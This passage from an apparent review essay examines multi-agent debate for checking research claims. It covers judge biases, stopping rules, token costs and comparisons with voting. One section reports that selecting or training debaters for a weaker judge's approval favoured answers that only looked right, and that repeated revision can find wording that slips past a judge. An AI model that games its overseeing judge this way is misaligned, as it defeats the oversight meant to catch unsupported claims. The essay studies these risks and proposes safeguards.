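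The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. They relied on this in 42% of their explanations for pairs written for the same question, compared with 5% for pairs written for different questions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs. A judge of research claims might make a similar mistake by rewarding a record for staying close to the claim's wording when a careful builder would have narrowed the claim.

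Ji lists two more biases that a judge can inherit from its underlying model, a preference for longer answers and a preference for its own output, but does not measure either. A preference for length would usually favour the builder, whose case has many parts, over a verifier whose best objection may fit in one sentence. Equal word limits for the two closing statements would reduce this advantage.

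The ART experiments offer only weak evidence of self-preference. In all 12 comparisons, accuracy was 3 to 16 points higher with Llama 3.3 70B as a separate judge than with the model judging its own arguments. But Llama was also the most capable model in the experiment, which could explain the whole difference. If the builder, verifier and judge all run on one model, a preference for its own style need not favour either debater, but it might still lead the judge to rely more on the agents' summaries than on the less familiar prose of the papers.

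### What happens when debaters compete for the judge's approval

The judge can influence the arguments as well as the verdict. A developer may train debaters to win, or have them write many candidate arguments and keep those that the judge scores highest. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the second method as a less compute-intensive substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the proposer was right.

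The researchers then simulated drawing *n* answers at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If a pool of *N* answers is ranked from 1 (the lowest score) to *N* (the highest), the chance of ending up with the answer ranked *r* is

(*r*/*N*)*ⁿ* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)*ⁿ*.

The first term is the chance that no draw beats this answer, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse than it. With 50 answers and ten draws, the answer the judge ranks highest is selected 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Increasing *n* therefore selects more strongly for answers the judge ranks highly.

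When the judge saw only the answers, the effect of stronger selection depended on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of puzzles than ARC-AGI-2, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. On LiveCodeBench's programming questions, the selected answers won more often but were correct less often, so selection favored answers that only looked right to the judge.

Adding a critic fixed this. On LiveCodeBench and a set of formal mathematics problems, the proposer won less often with a critic present, and its selected answers were more often correct. Selecting the critiques that the judge found most damaging gave no measurable improvement over ordinary critiques, although with 28 questions in the main analysis, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

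A round of rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered it on the mathematics. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add nothing, but they counted changes in the judge's yes-or-no verdict, whereas in the selection experiment a small change in the judge's estimate can decide which of 50 answers wins, even if the verdict on each stays the same. The extra text alone does not explain the gains, because on programming and puzzles debate also beat a proposer allowed correspondingly more thinking.

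The critics ran without a private reasoning step, so they often raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them. A verifier should therefore test its objections before submitting them and drop the ones that fail.

Selection is milder than training because it can only choose among arguments the model already writes. Training could teach debaters tricks that work on the judge across many questions, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. Rewarding a critic only when a proposal fails also encourages it to attack correct proposals.

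A system can accidentally select for persuasion even if it never trains its debaters. Each time the judge returns *revise*, the builder gets another chance to find wording that passes. If the judge wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the claim has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being accepted within five attempts. Real revisions resemble one another, so the actual chance would probably be lower. A second judge could reduce the risk by checking accepted claims against their sources, provided the builder never received that judge's feedback on earlier drafts.

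## When the debate stops and what it costs

After each round, the system must decide whether another is worth running. It can run a fixed number of rounds, or stop when the agents agree, when they report being certain, or when the record no longer changes. According to *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), leading systems use a fixed number of rounds with preset rules for stopping early.

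### Fixed rounds, agreement and certainty

Stopping after a fixed number of rounds wastes model calls on easy claims and can end the debate too early on hard ones, but more elaborate rules don't easily outperform it. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of GPT-4o-mini on five question-answering tests. In each round, every copy read the answers of two others chosen at random.

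| When the debate stopped | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| After 14 rounds | 76.9 | 57,380 |
| After 3 rounds | 77.3 | 12,360 |
| When the majority answer held steady | 76.1 | 13,820 |
| When it held steady and few agents disagreed or switched | 77.2 | 18,600 |

The rules are too close in accuracy to rank, but their costs differ widely. The comparison favours the three-round limit, though, because both adaptive rules required the majority to hold through two successive rounds and so could never stop before round 3. Short debates also lower accuracy for some models. GPT-4.1 scored 96.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the full debate but only 91.3% after three rounds.

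A system that stops a debate when the agents agree needs a way to measure agreement. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* uses Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all the agents give the same answer and rises as their answers diverge. For five agents choosing between two answers, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split 0.97. Entropy doesn't show whether the agents agreed because of the evidence or because some of them gave in. It can also stay the same while agents change their answers. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes pairs of agents that keep swapping answers, which leaves one vote for each answer in every round. The system treats this pattern as a sign that more debate between the pair is pointless and passes the question to another stage.

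The debaters' reported confidence is the least safe signal for ending a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters running on different models estimated their own chance of winning at 72.9% on average at the start and 83.3% at the end. The two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so the average should have been 50% throughout. A system that waited for both sides to be confident would eventually stop, but their confidence would mostly reflect how long they had been arguing.

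### VerifyAgent's change score

Eze avoids asking the agents anything and compares the builder's record before and after each round. The program pairs sub-claims whose wording is identical in both versions. A pair counts as changed if its status is different or its confidence has moved by more than 0.10. If *m* pairs have changed, the score is

Δ = *m* / (number of entries in the larger record).

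VerifyAgent starts another round if the score is 0.10 or more and halts if it is lower. Suppose that one round changes the invented record of five sub-claims about debate as follows:

| Sub-claim | Before | After | Counts as a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Beats a single answer | Supported, 0.85 | Supported, 0.80 | No, moved by only 0.05 |
| 2. Beats a majority vote | Contested, 0.60 | Contested, 0.75 | Yes, moved by 0.15 |
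| 3. Holds for the strongest models | Unknown, 0.70 | Unknown, 0.70 | No |
| 4. Holds in specialist fields | Unknown, 0.55 | Supported, 0.65 | Yes, new status |
| 5. Holds when most start out wrong | Refuted, 0.80 | Refuted, 0.80 | No |
| 6. Holds for questions with no single answer | (absent) | Unknown, 0.60 | No, nothing to pair it with |

Two changes in a record that now has six entries give 2/6, or 0.33, so the debate continues.

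Suppose the builder starts from the same five entries but finds better studies and rewrites three of them. It replaces "The gain holds for the strongest current models", marked unknown, with "The gain disappears for the strongest current models", marked supported. It also narrows the sub-claims about majority voting and specialist fields and marks both as supported. The program can pair only the two unchanged entries, so the score is 0/5 and the system halts, even though this is the round in which the builder learned the most. If each sub-claim had a permanent number, the program would have found three changes among five entries, a score of 0.60.

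Eze acknowledges that the rule understates change when claims are added, dropped or reworded. In research assessment, a builder mostly makes these kinds of changes. Narrowing or qualifying a sub-claim changes its wording, and dropping one removes it. Re-citing keeps the wording, but a new source counts only if the status or confidence also changes. The builder could therefore use all four kinds of repair in one round and still get a score of 0.

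The threshold's effect also depends on the record's length. With ten entries or fewer, a single change gives a score of at least 0.10, so any counted change keeps the debate going. With eleven entries, one change gives 0.09 and the system halts, even if that change refuted the sub-claim that all the others depend on.

### VerifyAgent's second experiment

Eze compared the rule with fixed limits of one and three rounds, using the same 40 hypotheses each time.

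| | Change-score rule | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per run | 8.28 | 8.00 | 19.52 |
| Average rounds | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| Runs that ended with over 30% of claims unresolved | 77.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% |

Eze emphasises that the stopping rule used less than half as many calls as three fixed rounds. But the rule nearly always stopped the debate after one round, and a fixed limit of one round used slightly fewer calls.

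VerifyAgent stopped so early because the program that stood in for the human researcher never supplied any information, so the score after the first round was exactly 0 in 36 of the 40 runs. Eze reasonably argues that a good verifier should stop when it receives no new information, as VerifyAgent did. But almost any rule that compares two versions of a record would do the same. The experiment included hardly any of the harder cases, in which new evidence arrives and the system has to judge whether the record has incorporated it.

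Eze calls a run "premature" if it ends with more than 30% of its claims unresolved. By that definition, 31 of the 40 runs under the rule were premature, compared with 35 under one fixed round and 34 under three. The rule can't explain much of this difference, because it averaged 1.05 rounds per run, which is only about two extra rounds across all 40 runs. The label is also misleading, because almost as many runs were premature after three rounds as after one, so most of them probably lacked evidence rather than time.

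### Stopping when the judges' accuracy levels off

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test to decide when to stop the debate. Seven copies of a model each judge every item in a dataset, for example by choosing the better of two answers. They then read one another's reasoning and judge again, for up to ten rounds.

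After each round, the method counts how many of the seven judges are right on each item and fits a curve to the distribution of their accuracy. The curve combines two Beta-Binomial distributions, which lets it have one peak for items that most judges get right and another for items that most get wrong. Let *F*ₜ(*x*) be the share of the fitted distribution at or below accuracy *x* after round *t*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the curves of two successive rounds:

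*D*ₜ = maxₓ |*F*ₜ(*x*) − *F*ₜ₋₁(*x*)|.

If 40% of the distribution lies below an accuracy of 0.5 after one round and 37% does after the next, the gap at 0.5 is 0.03. The debate ends when the largest gap at any accuracy stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

With four families of small or mid-sized models, the stopping rule ended the debate after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten. Hu and colleagues also compared the rule with a fixed three rounds, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on six datasets. The adaptive version took four to eight rounds according to their own figures, although they describe it as using fewer rounds than the fixed version. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 0.03 to 0.61 points, far less than the margins of error of two to six points.

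A more basic limitation for research assessment is that the method can't be applied to a single new claim. It counts *correct* judges, which requires known verdicts, and it fits its curve to a whole dataset at once. A developer could still use it in advance, on claims with known verdicts, to choose a sensible number of rounds.

### Why stability is not correctness

In the same experiments, the seven judges began with a wide spread of opinions on JudgeBench, a test of choosing between two answers. By the second round of discussion, they were mostly either all right or all wrong. Both outcomes are stable, and telling them apart requires the answer key.

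A debate can also end with less accurate answers than a majority vote without debate. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether statements about sport were plausible, the majority vote was right 81.8% of the time. Accuracy was 73.7% when the stopping rule ended the debate after seven rounds, and letting the debate run to ten rounds raised it only to 74.0%.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measured whether agreement distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated, and after each round a separate Claude Opus 4.6 judge scored their agreement from 0 to 1. The program then calculated how many times more likely that score was in a debate heading for a right answer than in one heading for a wrong answer. It multiplied these ratios across rounds and stopped the debate when the product exceeded 19 or fell below 1/19, or after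 eight rounds. In Morandi's illustration, a score of 0.85 is about 111 times more likely in a debate heading for a right answer, so the program stops at once, while a score near 0.55 is equally likely in both kinds of debate, so the debate continues.

On GSM8K, the rule stopped after one round in nearly every case. It used 4.06 calls per question, compared with 15 for five fixed rounds, and scored 97% instead of 99%, a difference that could be chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the agreement score averaged 0.93 in debates that reached the right answer and 0.95 in debates that reached a wrong one. The score didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the rule ran to its limit on 99.5% of questions and used about twice as many calls as five rounds. Each test had only 40 questions, and models this accurate would get perhaps two or three of the MMLU questions wrong, so the average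 for wrong answers is rough. On both tests, a single vote among the three models, at three calls per question, did as well as five rounds of debate.

A better stopping rule also has limited benefit if the final answer is chosen poorly. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a trained model that decides when to end a debate and which answer to return. With Llama-3.1-8B debaters, the model reached 67.2% accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy was 62.4% when the model decided only when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 63.6% when the debate always ran for three rounds and the model only chose the answer.

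The reason a debate about a research claim stopped is worth recording. VerifyAgent's runs mostly stopped because the agents had no new material to read. A judge given this reason can return *revise* or ask for another search, but a judge given only an unchanged record may treat the lack of change as support for the claim.

### Debating only some of the claims

Not starting a debate may save the most tokens. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, compared a single agent with a debate on six tests. On medical exam questions, debate raised accuracy from 76.6% to 81.9% and tokens per question from 653 to 4,034. It corrected 11.9% of the answers, changed 6.6% from right to wrong, and did not change whether the other 81.5% were right. Each additional right answer therefore took about 64,000 additional tokens.

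Identifying the 11.9% in advance is difficult. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with high confidence, so they had the agent argue against its own answer before any debate. They then used a small classifier to detect signs of hesitation, such as hedging, and determine whether to start a debate. This cut token use by up to 92%.

On some tasks, a model's confidence can still help decide which cases to debate. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash label whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or is unrelated to it. Only pairs below a confidence threshold went to a debate, with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. Debating the least certain 14% gave a macro-F1 of 0.585, compared with 0.561 for debating everything and 0.562 for debating nothing. Part of the gain may come from handing hard cases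 to a better model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 without debate. Baba and Chudziak also appear to have chosen the threshold on the test data, which would inflate the result.

*CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) selects claims for debate by their evidence instead of the model's confidence. The system runs on GPT-4o and answers questions about a central bank's annual report by splitting each question into up to eight claims. Each kind of evidence has a fixed weight that depends on the type of claim. For a claim about a number, a table cell is worth 0.55, a calculation 0.30, a passage of text 0.10 and a chart 0.05. The system adds up the weights of the kinds of evidence it has found and sends the claim to debate if the total is below 0.75. For example, a number supported by a table cell and a passage scores 0.65 and goes to debate, while one supported by a table cell and a calculation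 scores 0.85 and skips it.

One agent drafts the claim and another lists its faults, grading each as low, medium or high. Only a high-grade fault triggers a rebuttal, and there can be at most two rebuttals. The system sent 64.6% of cases to debate. Its faithfulness score, which measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the answers, was 0.889 with debate and 0.770 without. The share of fully correct answers was 59.2% with debate and 52.4% without. Faria and colleagues note that they did not test a fixed number of rounds or measure the additional calls, and all 500 questions concern one report. The results favour debate over no debate, but they don't show that choosing which claims to debate was better than debating them all.

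The selection rule also has a gap that matters for research claims, because the total depends on which kinds of evidence exist, not on whether they agree. For a claim about causes, one passage of text is worth exactly 0.75, which is enough for the claim to skip the debate. For example, "The exchange itself causes the gain" would skip the debate with only one sentence from an abstract as evidence. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that overstated causes are the fault least likely to reach the agent that looks for them.

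## Does debate make the assessment more reliable?

A debate system usually differs from a single model in several ways at once. It may run on a better model, make more calls or read more papers, and the outcome it is scored against may come from an AI judge with similar tendencies. Any of these could explain a higher score. In a fair test, both systems use the same model, the same amount of computation and the same evidence, and they are scored against an outcome determined without using either system.

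Several of the experiments described earlier don't meet one of these conditions. Ji's panel and the single agent it was compared with ran on different models, and no single agent in the Tool-MAD experiment had access to both debaters' sources. Debate also gives each agent a chance to revise its answer, so comparing it with a single answer isn't enough to isolate the effect of debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna controlled for this by having agents revise alone.

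To compare debate with a single model at equal computation, researchers usually use self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Four agents debating for five rounds make 20 calls, so the equivalent is a vote among 20 separate answers. Even then, the debate uses more tokens because the agents read one another's answers. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and an answer 500. Twenty separate answers use 20 × 700 = 14,000 tokens. If each debater rereads the question and all four previous answers before every later round, the debate uses about 46,000.

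### Early gains and early doubts

The first results were encouraging. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debating copies of a model did better than a single copy, and *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) credits later forms of debate with gains in arithmetic and strategic reasoning. The doubts also date from 2023. Smit and colleagues found that debate could do worse than a single model with self-consistency, according to Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*

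Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*. The frameworks did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even when they used more computation. In January 2026, Li and colleagues released M3MAD-Bench, a larger benchmark that covers nine models and five domains and includes images as well as text. Thrift (2026), in a review also titled *M3MAD-Bench*, considers the benchmark's results a reason for caution in designing multi-agent verification systems.

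### Authors rank reports on their own papers

Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, ran an experiment much closer to research assessment. For each of 44 economics meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, they asked its authors to rank three AI reports on the paper by how useful each was for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. They registered the experiment in advance, hid which system had written each report, and held all three reports to the same length and template.

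The authors preferred the single pass. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports, these differences imply average ranks of about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research, compared with 2 for each if the authors had no preference.

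Debate's loss is more convincing because Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass. The effect of keeping the reports to a common length is less clear. It prevented a report from winning just by being longer, but it gave a tool that found more problems no extra space to explain them.

The experiment measured perceived usefulness, not factual accuracy. An author could prefer a modest suggestion to a correct objection that would invalidate the paper. The papers were also finished, and Havranek and Irsova treat whether AI should referee papers as a separate question.

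They also found a large gap between human and AI preferences. Authors who recalled the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last. Part of this gap could arise because referees comment on drafts, so their complaints may look irrelevant beside a finished paper that has already dealt with them. Authors may also be more likely to remember a report that helped.

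Those explanations do not apply to the comparison among the three AI reports. Gemini was the only judge whose model family had written none of them, so a preference for its own style would not explain its ranking. Gemini would have ranked paper-workshop first, so if Havranek and Irsova had used it as the judge instead of the authors, they would have concluded that debate helps.

People sometimes agree with AI judges about such reports. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 and former journal editors both preferred feedback written by Claude to reports by paid experts. The papers' authors, however, rated most of the human reports highly. Editors and authors may want different things from a review, so even human judgments of its quality depend on who is judging.

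### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

Medical researchers who write a systematic review first decide which of several thousand studies to include. Their decisions provide an outcome that no AI system influenced. *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) used 28 such reviews, with 66,622 candidate studies in total. GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered questions about whether a study met the inclusion criteria. A program turned the answers into scores and ranked the studies.

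The researchers then combined the models in several ways. In the vote, they averaged the models' scores. In the debate, each model read the other two models' answers and reasoning once and could then change its own answer. In a third method, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded the three answers, and the program weighted each answer by its grade.

The table gives results for 20 reviews of treatments and 8 reviews of diagnostic tests. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant studies are nearer the top of the list. "Work saved" is the share of studies that a person could leave unread and still find 95% of the relevant ones, minus the 5% that a random order would save.

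| Method | Precision, treatments | Precision, diagnostics | Work saved, treatments | Work saved, diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 0.290 | 0.182 | 0.430 | 0.407 |
| Claude 3 Haiku after debate | 0.419 | 0.286 | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4o Mini alone | 0.395 | 0.271 | 0.464 | 0.428 |
| GPT-4o Mini after debate | 0.376 | 0.271 | 0.449 | 0.534 |
| Vote without debate | 0.462 | 0.341 | 0.606 | 0.680 |
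| Vote after debate | 0.456 | 0.328 | 0.589 | 0.579 |
| Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.452 | 0.345 | 0.525 | 0.593 |

Voting did best overall. Grading had slightly higher precision on the diagnostic reviews, but it cost about $1,610 across all 28 reviews, compared with $111 for voting.

The two voting rows are a nearly fair comparison because they use the same three models and the same abstracts. One exchange of reasoning raised the cost to about $526 and lowered all four figures. However, the program scored each answer together with its reasoning before the debate, but scored the answer alone afterwards, because the new reasoning might include criticism of the old answer. This change may have made the ranking coarser, so the lower figures don't prove that the discussion itself did harm.

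Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model, gained the most from debate. But it had read the answers of two better models, and after the debate its scores correlated more closely with theirs than with its own earlier ones. It is therefore fairer to compare its post-debate scores with the three-model vote, which did better on every measure in the table. Akinseloyin and colleagues attribute the vote's success to the differences between the models, which shrank once the models had read one another's answers.

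These are small models from 2024. Screening is part of the builder's work because it checks whether a paper is relevant, so a result on screening may not hold for judging what the paper proves.

### When one agent is right and the majority is wrong

A vote discards a right answer that only a minority holds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, use the term *recoverable headroom* for the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the majority is wrong. They then divide debate's gain over a vote into three parts:

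gain = *HR* + *NI* − *VL*

Here *H* is the headroom, and *R* is the share of it that debate recovers. *N* is the share of questions that no agent gets right at first, and *I* is the share of those that debate gets right. *V* is the share of questions that the vote gets right, and *L* is the share of those that debate gets wrong.

Suppose a vote is right on 70 of 100 claims, one agent in the minority is right on another 15, and no agent is right on the last 15. If debate recovers six of the minority answers, finds one correct answer that no agent had, and changes three of the vote's 70 correct answers to wrong ones, it gains 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 claims over the vote. Without the six minority answers, it would have lost two.

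Zhao and colleagues compared a vote among 20 answers with the majority answer after three rounds of debate among four agents. They treat the two methods as having the same budget. Across eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, debate averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B and the vote averaged 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%.

Most of Qwen's gain from debate came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Across the other seven sets, the gain was only 0.8 points. OLMo's accuracy rose on graduate-level science questions and fell on both sets of mathematics problems.

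To increase the headroom, the researchers also made variants of each model by adding small random changes to its weights, then picked four that together covered more questions. Across five runs, these teams beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average.

Debate still lost many of the right answers these teams began with. In one test, at least one of four Qwen agents was right at the start on 84.0% of questions, and the initial vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, the vote was right on 76.3%, but the share of questions with any right answer had fallen to the same figure. The agents had converged, so a judge who saw only their final answers could not recover the minority answers they had dropped. A research assessor can avoid this loss by keeping every agent's first answer and passing it to the judge.

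Part of a debate's gain could come from the judge that reads the final answers. To check this, Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, after every round. This step raised accuracy on the initial answers from 76.1% to 76.5%, while accuracy after the third round was 78.5%. The exchange between agents therefore added about two points beyond what the final step added. However, the comparison does not equalise computation, and the agents might have gained as much by revising their own answers without debating.

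In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to reasons or only count answers, as the model of Choi and colleagues assumes. They took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the arguments in length. On both sets of questions, the correct arguments moved both models further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did, so these models evidently do more than count. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such progress in debate and behaved much as Choi and colleagues' model predicts.

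Zhao and colleagues conclude that their results do not show debate to be generally better than voting. For example, on one set of mathematics problems, the OLMo teams had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom but finished below the initial vote.

### Competing, agreeing or supplying what is missing

Chen and colleagues examined whether debaters' instructions explain debate's mixed record. In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned answer and tries to persuade a judge. In consensus debate, the agents revise their answers towards agreement. The study added a collaborative version, in which agents supply evidence the other has missed, concede good points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checks that their quotations match the source exactly. The two agents debate only if they initially disagree.

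The agents looked for mistakes in GPT-4's responses to three tasks, including one in which GPT-4 had checked claims against evidence. GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B and also acted as judge. The table gives F2 scores, averaged over ten runs and multiplied by 100. F2 resembles F1 but penalises a missed mistake more than a false alarm.

| System | Checking claims | Average of all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
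| GPT-4o-mini alone | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| Competitive debate | 63.8 | 62.1 |
| Consensus debate | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 85.1 | 83.5 |

Competitive debaters often misread the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, while consensus debaters tended to repeat each other. On average, collaborative debate scored 2.6 points higher than the better of the two models alone, but a weak partner could lower the score. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and 79.4 when paired with the much weaker Mistral Small.

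Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. Collaborative debate used about 14,700 tokens per item and beat sampling 14 answers from either model alone, which took about as many tokens. Voting between the two models levelled off at a score of about 82, even with 28 answers in total.

F2 makes the scores look better than they are. If 60% of the responses contained a mistake, a checker that flagged every response would score 88. In the published scores from a separate run, with Llama as first debater and judge on the claim-checking task, collaborative debate found about 99% of the mistakes, up from 92% for Llama alone. The share of its flags that were right fell from 66% to 64%. That would be a good trade when most items are faulty, but false alarms would matter much more for a verifier checking citations, of which perhaps 2% are bad.

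Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for competition's failure. Suppose both debaters send messages that sound the same whether their answer is right or wrong. Because the judge learns nothing from these messages, it does best to ignore them, and neither debater can then gain by changing its message. This is an equilibrium, so competition alone can't guarantee that debate will help the judge. Competition may still help in some cases, and they accept that other experiments have found competitive debates useful.

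The proof also ranks collaborative debate above consensus debate, and consensus debate above competitive debate. Part of this ranking follows from the definitions, which use the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the other two. The measured scores are therefore better evidence than the ranking.

### Six reviewers and one AI-written paper

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, tested debate as a source of feedback for AI systems that write papers. Their RoundtableReview has six reviewers, all running on GLM-5.2, with roles such as academic expert and technical expert. A review proceeds as follows:

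1. Each reviewer works alone and writes at most three comments.
2. The reviewers assess one another's comments, and the system drops any comment that at least three of the other five oppose.
3. The author of each surviving comment keeps, revises or withdraws it.
4. The reviewers vote, and a chair merges the approved comments into three to six recommendations.

Zhou and colleagues gave the votes different weights, which they chose by tuning. With the published weights, a comment from the "cross-domain researcher" could pass by 3.15 to 3.09 if the academic expert and the "strategic leader" voted for it and three others voted against it.

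Two AI systems wrote drafts of 40 papers from supplied ideas and experiment logs, then revised them using feedback. Three AI judges compared the first and second drafts. For papers written by ARIS, one of the two systems, Claude Fable 5 chose the revision 92.5% of the time after feedback from RoundtableReview and 90% of the time after feedback from a single GLM-5.2. The difference was larger when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, at 97.5% for RoundtableReview and 75% for the single reviewer.

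These percentages measure how often a revision improved the draft, not by how much. When Claude Fable 5 compared the two revised ARIS papers directly, each method won 42.5% of the time on overall quality. The single reviewer's papers won more often on scientific depth (47.5% to 25%) and presentation of evidence (50% to 25%), while RoundtableReview's won more often on clarity (57.5% to 7.5%). Zhou and colleagues report that their system beat the baselines overall, including in a blind human evaluation, and that both the discussion and the weighted vote contributed.

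The single reviewer and the panel used the same model, but the panel called it many more times. The panel's reviewers also searched sources such as arXiv, patents and GitHub, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe no search for the single reviewer. The direct comparison therefore tests the combined effect of the panel, the extra calls and the search.

One of the panel's rules would also be a poor fit for research assessment. Reviewers may not list a limitation as a weakness if the paper already acknowledges it. This rule spares authors repetitive comments, but a limitation can make a claim too broad even when the paper acknowledges it.

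### Why the results differ

The table puts these studies beside the main comparisons from earlier sections.

| Study | Task | Models | Baseline | Outcome | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havranek and Irsova | Feedback on 44 meta-analyses | Frontier models of 2026 | Single pass | Authors' rankings | Worse by 0.66 and 0.57 ranks |
| Akinseloyin and colleagues | Screening for 28 reviews | Three small models of 2024 | Vote without debate | Human inclusion decisions | Slightly lower precision, higher cost |
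| Zhao and colleagues | Mathematics, science and exam questions | Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B | Vote among 20 answers | Answer key | Better by 3.2 and 1.9 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses | GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B | Better single model | Benchmark labels | Collaborative: better by 2.6 points. Competitive: worse by 18.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Feedback on 40 AI-written papers | GLM-5.2 | One GLM-5.2 reviewer | AI judges and human evaluators | Better overall, but level in one direct comparison |
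| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Mathematics and exam questions | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Revising alone | Answer key | Worse in all six comparisons, two of them close |
| Elasky and colleagues | Judging code and puzzles | Strong debaters, weaker judges | One-sided advocacy | Automatic tests | Better in three of five pairings |
| Jeong and colleagues (Tool-MAD) | Fact-checking | GPT-4o-mini | Debate over documents retrieved once | Benchmark labels | Better by 3.0 points, possibly chance |
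| Ji | Checking scientific claims | GPT-5.5 panel | GPT-5 mini | Benchmark labels | Worse by 4.4 points |

Different baselines could explain why Zhao and colleagues' findings differ from Bertalanič and Fortuna's. If most of debate's benefit comes from the chance to revise an answer, debate can beat a vote among first answers and still lose to agents that revise alone. Zhao and colleagues also used a newer Qwen model, which may be better at recognising a sound argument.

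Chen and colleagues found competitive debate harmful, while Elasky and colleagues found that debate could help a weak judge. Again the baselines differ, and a one-sided advocate is easier to beat than a good single model. The roles also differ, since Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposed answer, whereas a competitive debater has to defend its assigned answer even when that answer is wrong.

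Chen and colleagues also found that collaborative debate beat a vote, but they used two models, so a vote had no majority whenever the models disagreed. Akinseloyin and colleagues found no benefit from debating before a vote. Their baseline averaged the scores of three different models, which made it much stronger, and their debaters had no program to check quotations.

The disagreement over feedback on papers is harder to settle. Havranek and Irsova asked human authors to rank reports on finished work, while Zhou and colleagues measured what AI writers did with feedback on early drafts, which probably had more to fix. AI judges may account for part of the difference, because Gemini reversed the authors' preference. But the human evaluators also favoured RoundtableReview, so the choice of judge can't explain all of it. An experiment that gave both kinds of feedback to the same authors, on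 drafts they still had to revise, could distinguish between the remaining explanations.
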